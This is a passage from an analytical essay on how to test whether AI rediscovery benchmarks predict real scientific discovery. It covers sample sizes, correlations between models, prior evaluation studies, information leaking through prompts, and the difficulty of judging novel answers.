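Here r_RO is the correlation between rediscovery and success on open questions, and r_RG and r_OG are the correlations of each with general ability. Suppose general ability correlates 0.8 with rediscovery and 0.75 with success on open questions. General ability alone would then produce an r_RO of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The partial correlation would be zero, and ordinary benchmarks would predict discovery just as well without the rediscovery test. If r_RO were 0.8 instead, the partial correlation would be about 0.5, and the rediscovery test would be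 worth having.

With 12 systems, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be close to zero or very strong. Researchers would need about 30 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5 with a standard two-sided 5% test.

Each system also needs to attempt many open questions. Suppose the systems' true success rates average 15%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If each system gets only 20 questions, most of the differences between their scores will be due to luck, and a true correlation of 0.6 will show up as about 0.32. With 200 questions each, it will show up as about 0.54.

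Thirty truly separate systems would be hard to find, because many agents run on the same few models. Bisht and colleagues cite Ríos-García and colleagues, who found that the base model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in agents' success and the software around it for 1.5%. Testing two agents that share a model is therefore close to testing one system twice. If 12 agents run on four models and those sharing a model score almost alike, the study has about four independent data points. With four, the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.6 runs from −0.85 to 0.99.

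Models from different companies are not fully independent either. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four providers to read papers and propose hypotheses that extended them. On a set of materials-science papers, the average similarity was 0.64 between hypotheses from different providers and 0.72 between repeated answers from the same model. The effective number of distinct ideas in ten hypotheses rose only from 2.9 when they all came from one model to 3.6 when they came from ten. If most systems propose similar ideas, they will succeed or fail together on an open question, so the study needs a wide range of questions as well as systems.

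### From test questions to whole projects

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) has already scored the same models on both short questions and longer projects, though not on rediscovery. Its 1,125 questions cover 43 common research situations, such as working out a molecule's structure from a laboratory measurement. In its eight projects, a model proposed a hypothesis, received the result of a simulation or calculation, and tried again.

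Models' scores on questions and on projects often agreed. Models that were good at algebra questions were also good at finding the equations behind a set of data. But there were large mismatches in both directions. GPT-5 scored 85% on questions about retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a molecule to the reactions that could make it. In the project to plan a complete route, the leading models often proposed invalid molecules or reactions and did no better than traditional programs. The best language model on that project was GPT-4o, an older model that had scored lower on most of the questions.

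The opposite happened with transition metal complexes, molecules built around a metal atom. No model predicted their properties well, but three found the most polarisable complex (the one whose electrons an electric field shifts most easily) among 1.37 million candidates in fewer than 100 suggestions. Song and colleagues conclude that a sense of which direction to search in can make up for gaps in detailed knowledge.

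Success at one part of a project predicted success at the whole in some of the eight projects but not in others, and it would have been difficult to guess which beforehand. This matters for rediscovery tests because a test that requires only a hypothesis also measures one part of a project. The evidence is limited, however, because the models date from 2025, eight projects are too few to measure a correlation well, and every project had a numerical goal chosen by a person.

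Song and colleagues also found that four leading models from different companies tended to do well and badly in the same situations. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' scores was above 0.8. This is further evidence that a dozen current models provide fewer than a dozen independent cases.

### Training two copies of one model

An experiment can show whether getting better at rediscovery makes a system better at discovery, which even a strong partial correlation can't establish. Researchers would train one copy of a model to rediscover published insights, as He-Yueya and colleagues did with GIANTS, and a second copy on a matched task, such as accurately summarising what two papers have in common. Both tasks would use the same papers, the same amount of computing and answers of similar length. Without the second copy, practice at writing about science could explain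 any improvement at discovery.

Both copies would then answer open questions, and judges would check the answers without knowing which copy had written them. If training raised the true success rate from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 200 open questions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided 5% test. If it raised the rate to 30%, they would need about 62 per group.

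Giving both copies the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose both copies succeed on 8% of the questions, only the rediscovery copy succeeds on another 12%, and only the other copy on another 2%. The success rates are still 20% and 10%, but about 110 questions would be enough. Using the same questions doesn't reduce the number needed if one copy's success on a question is unrelated to the other's.

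If each copy succeeded on 10% of 200 questions, researchers would find no difference, but the 95% interval would extend about six percentage points either way. That would rule out a doubling of the success rate but not a smaller improvement that a laboratory might still care about. Training also involves chance, so researchers should train several copies of each kind. Otherwise, they would learn only that one particular copy beat another.

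The cost of testing whether rediscovery predicts discovery depends mostly on how hard the answers are to check. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each about how to prompt language models. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and earned $20 an hour plus $600 on completion. At those rates, carrying out 400 ideas would take about 41,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work for one person, and cost over $1 million, not including computing. Mathematics would be a cheaper place to start because a computer can check proofs written in Lean, but a positive result there might not apply to fields that need experiments.

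### Testing what a system rejects

Neither of these studies would show whether a system succeeds by recognising good ideas or by proposing so many that some turn out to be right. To tell these apart, researchers need to test systems on ideas that failed as well as ideas that worked. They could collect unpublished ideas that someone had tried, remove the results, and ask each system which ones it would pursue. They would then report T, the share of successful ideas the system would pursue, and F, the share of failed ideas it would pursue.

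The failed ideas have to be ones that failed because they were wrong. A laboratory may abandon a good idea because a student leaves or the money runs out, and a test that counted such an idea as wrong would penalise a system for recognising its value. All the ideas should also be written in the same format. If the successes read like polished proposals and the failures like rough notes, a system could score well by judging the writing.

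Testing a system on 100 failed ideas would give only a rough estimate of F. If the system backs five of them, its F is 5%, with an exact 95% interval from 1.6% to 11%. If 5% of the ideas in the field are right and the system has a T of 60%, then between 22% and 66% of the ideas it backs would be right. With 400 failed ideas and the same F, that share would be between about 29% and 51%.

The results from Si and colleagues suggest that asking experts which ideas look wrong would not work well, although it would be much cheaper. As with the effectiveness ratings for these ideas, the AI system's early lead disappeared once researchers had carried the ideas out. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average overall rating fell from 5.38 to 3.41 for the AI system's ideas and from 4.60 to 3.97 for human experts' ideas. The 58 reviewers of the finished projects didn't know which ideas came from the AI system.

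The ratings of the proposals also did little to predict the ratings of the finished papers. The correlation between overall ratings before and after was −0.09 for the 24 AI ideas and 0.16 for the 19 human ones. The samples are small, and the interval for the AI ideas runs from about −0.48 to 0.32, so a moderate correlation is still possible. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether it did, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the earlier reviewers had mostly overlooked.

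The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model by the end of 2026, and all the ideas were about prompting. Newer models may propose ideas that hold up better when carried out. But the early ratings of the human ideas had the same weakness, so reliable labels for the third study will require people, or reliable agents, to carry the ideas out. Researchers could start with the 43 finished projects, but Si and colleagues published them all, so the results may already be in newer models' training data.

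### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also used unpublished work, as Penadés and Costa did. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they gave agents the main questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in data that could mislead a model built for tables.

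For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate computing credits, and web access. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers. They judged the quality of the work, so an agent could in principle pass with a different answer from theirs. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

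The authors said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, so a test of those hypotheses alone might have made the agents look much better. The agents also did almost all of the engineering without help. They failed mainly in testing their ideas, dropping promising hypotheses after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent most of its remaining time defending the claim that no suitable method existed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called the reasoning behind this claim "a huge leap".

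This mistake differs from backing too many wrong ideas. An agent that rejects everything after a weak experiment will have a low F but also a low T. The third study should include agents that run their own experiments, since a system might judge written proposals well and still misread its own results.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and found many of the same failures. But the study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they could not report that they had nothing worth publishing. Some of the researchers who led the study acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team published the reviews so that others can check the judgments.

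The study doesn't show that a rediscovery score would have misled anyone, because the agents didn't take a rediscovery test. But Kirgis and colleagues' method would suit the first of the four studies well. If a dozen systems took FIRE-Bench and then worked on 50 unpublished questions, researchers could compare the two sets of scores within weeks of the last run. The unpublished questions would still not strictly be open, because somebody already knows an answer to each and thinks it worth publishing.

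### Taking information out of the prompt

The remaining study would measure how much of a rediscovery score comes from the prompt. Lew, Cao and Buehler (2026) did a version of this in *ProjectionBench*, using 45 articles published in March 2026 about bioactive, mechanical and nanoscale materials. GPT-5 read each paper and extracted a topic, a research question of fewer than ten words, a null hypothesis (that the treatment makes no difference), the experimental procedure and the main result. Four models then predicted each paper's main result in one sentence, without web access.

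Each model made predictions at three levels of information. GPT-5 then compared the claims in the predictions with those in the real results, much as in FIRE-Bench, but checked only whether the claims described effects in the same direction. In the F1 scores below, 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Topic and question | Null hypothesis added | Procedure added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
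| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Removing the procedure changed the scores by less than 0.02, while removing both the procedure and the null hypothesis lowered them by 0.11 to 0.19. The null hypothesis names the treatment and the outcome that turned out to matter. A model given these can often infer from the study's publication that the treatment had an effect, which leaves only the direction to predict.

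A score of 0.70 from little more than a dozen words is less impressive than it looks, because a model that had read the finished paper wrote those words. One paper found that treating plant fibres with a natural potash salt gave a stiffer and more heat-resistant plastic composite than the usual treatment with sodium hydroxide. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both discussed potash even when given the least information, so the topic or question had evidently mentioned it, although choosing potash was probably the most original part of the research.

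The scoring was also lenient. With the full information, GPT-5.4 predicted that potash would be "comparable to or slightly better than" sodium hydroxide. It received a perfect score, even though the paper reported a significant improvement. Several of the papers on bioactive materials appear from their titles to be literature reviews, which summarise results that a model may already know. GPT-5.4 scored highest on this group at the lowest level of information (0.84), and its score fell to 0.77 with the full information. On papers about mechanical materials, its score rose from 0.64 to 0.82.

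Lew and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5, as the judge, may favour models from its own family. They also don't report the score from simple guessing, so readers can't tell how far above it 0.70 is. A program that always predicted that the new treatment works better might do quite well on materials papers.

A stronger version would continue removing information past the point where *ProjectionBench* stops. For the cf-PICI question, testers could have left out the group's 2023 paper, then stopped telling the system that the islands spread between species, and finally supplied only genetic data from many bacteria. The score at each step would show which part of the answer the system supplied itself. Testers would have to use a fresh copy of the system each time so that it couldn't remember the fuller prompt.

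One target would be enough to show where a particular answer came from, but measuring the average effect takes more targets. With 45 papers, the averages in the table are uncertain by about 0.07 to 0.11 either way. If the change in score from one level to the next has a standard deviation of 0.3 across papers, testers would need about 70 papers to have an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of 0.1.

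### What olympiad scores predict

Among people, scores on problems with known answers predict later discoveries to some extent. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2020) followed people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, contestants with higher scores later published more mathematics and received more citations. Defenders of rediscovery tests can fairly cite this result, because the olympiad's organisers know the answers and choose problems that students can solve in a few hours.

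The same link need not hold for models trained on the answers. Olympiad problems are new to the contestants, so a high score can't come from remembering the solutions. A student who had seen the problems beforehand might also get full marks, but nobody would expect those marks to predict a career in mathematics. In people, a high score also tends to go with qualities the contest doesn't measure, such as a lasting interest in mathematics and the patience to work on a problem for years. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on thousands of solved problems without giving it similar qualities.

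Even in people, scores only partly explain later achievement. Agarwal and Gaulé found that contestants from poorer countries went on to produce less mathematics than equally high-scoring contestants from richer countries, probably because they had fewer opportunities. AI systems also differ in the computing, tools and laboratory access that their developers provide, so researchers would have to keep these equal when comparing systems on open questions.

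Researchers can test whether training on answers weakens the link between rediscovery and discovery. The first study could include some models trained on rediscovery tasks and others of similar ability that were not. If the rediscovery score predicted discovery only among the models without that training, it would be useful until developers started to optimise for it.

### Waiting for answers and judging them

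Prospective tests are slow as well as expensive. Doctors reported a trial of Swanson's fish oil hypothesis three years after he proposed it, and a language model is out of date long before then. The results would still be useful, because they would show whether rediscovery tests can substitute for prospective ones. If rediscovery scores from 2027 predicted which systems' hypotheses held up by 2030, laboratories would have a reason to trust the scores of newer systems. They would need to repeat the study whenever developers changed how they train models, because the scores might no longer predict discovery.

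Automated laboratories could shorten the wait in some fields. King describes Eve, a robot for early drug discovery that tests compounds, learns from the results and chooses what to test next. A laboratory like this could check hundreds of hypotheses, but researchers would be measuring discovery only on questions its equipment can test.

In fields without a quick check, people have to judge whether an answer is a discovery, and they often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. When judges make such mistakes, a study needs many more questions. If they wrongly accept 10% of the failures and wrongly reject 10% of the successes, true success rates of 10% and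 20% will look like 18% and 26%, and the number of questions needed per group rises from about 200 to about 420.

Judges may also make their worst mistakes on the most important answers. Bisht and colleagues give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a crystal pattern with fivefold symmetry, which the accepted rules of crystallography didn't allow. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, and he received the Nobel Prize 29 years after making it. A panel of crystallographers in 1983 might well have marked it as an error, and a system that had predicted it would have lost points.

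Judges can reduce this risk by first deciding whether the evidence for an answer is sound, without considering whether the answer is plausible. A separate laboratory can then repeat the decisive experiment for each answer that passes. Some surprising answers will have no decisive experiment yet, and judges should be allowed to mark these undecided instead of failed. The researchers should publish the undecided answers so that others can rescore them when better evidence arrives.
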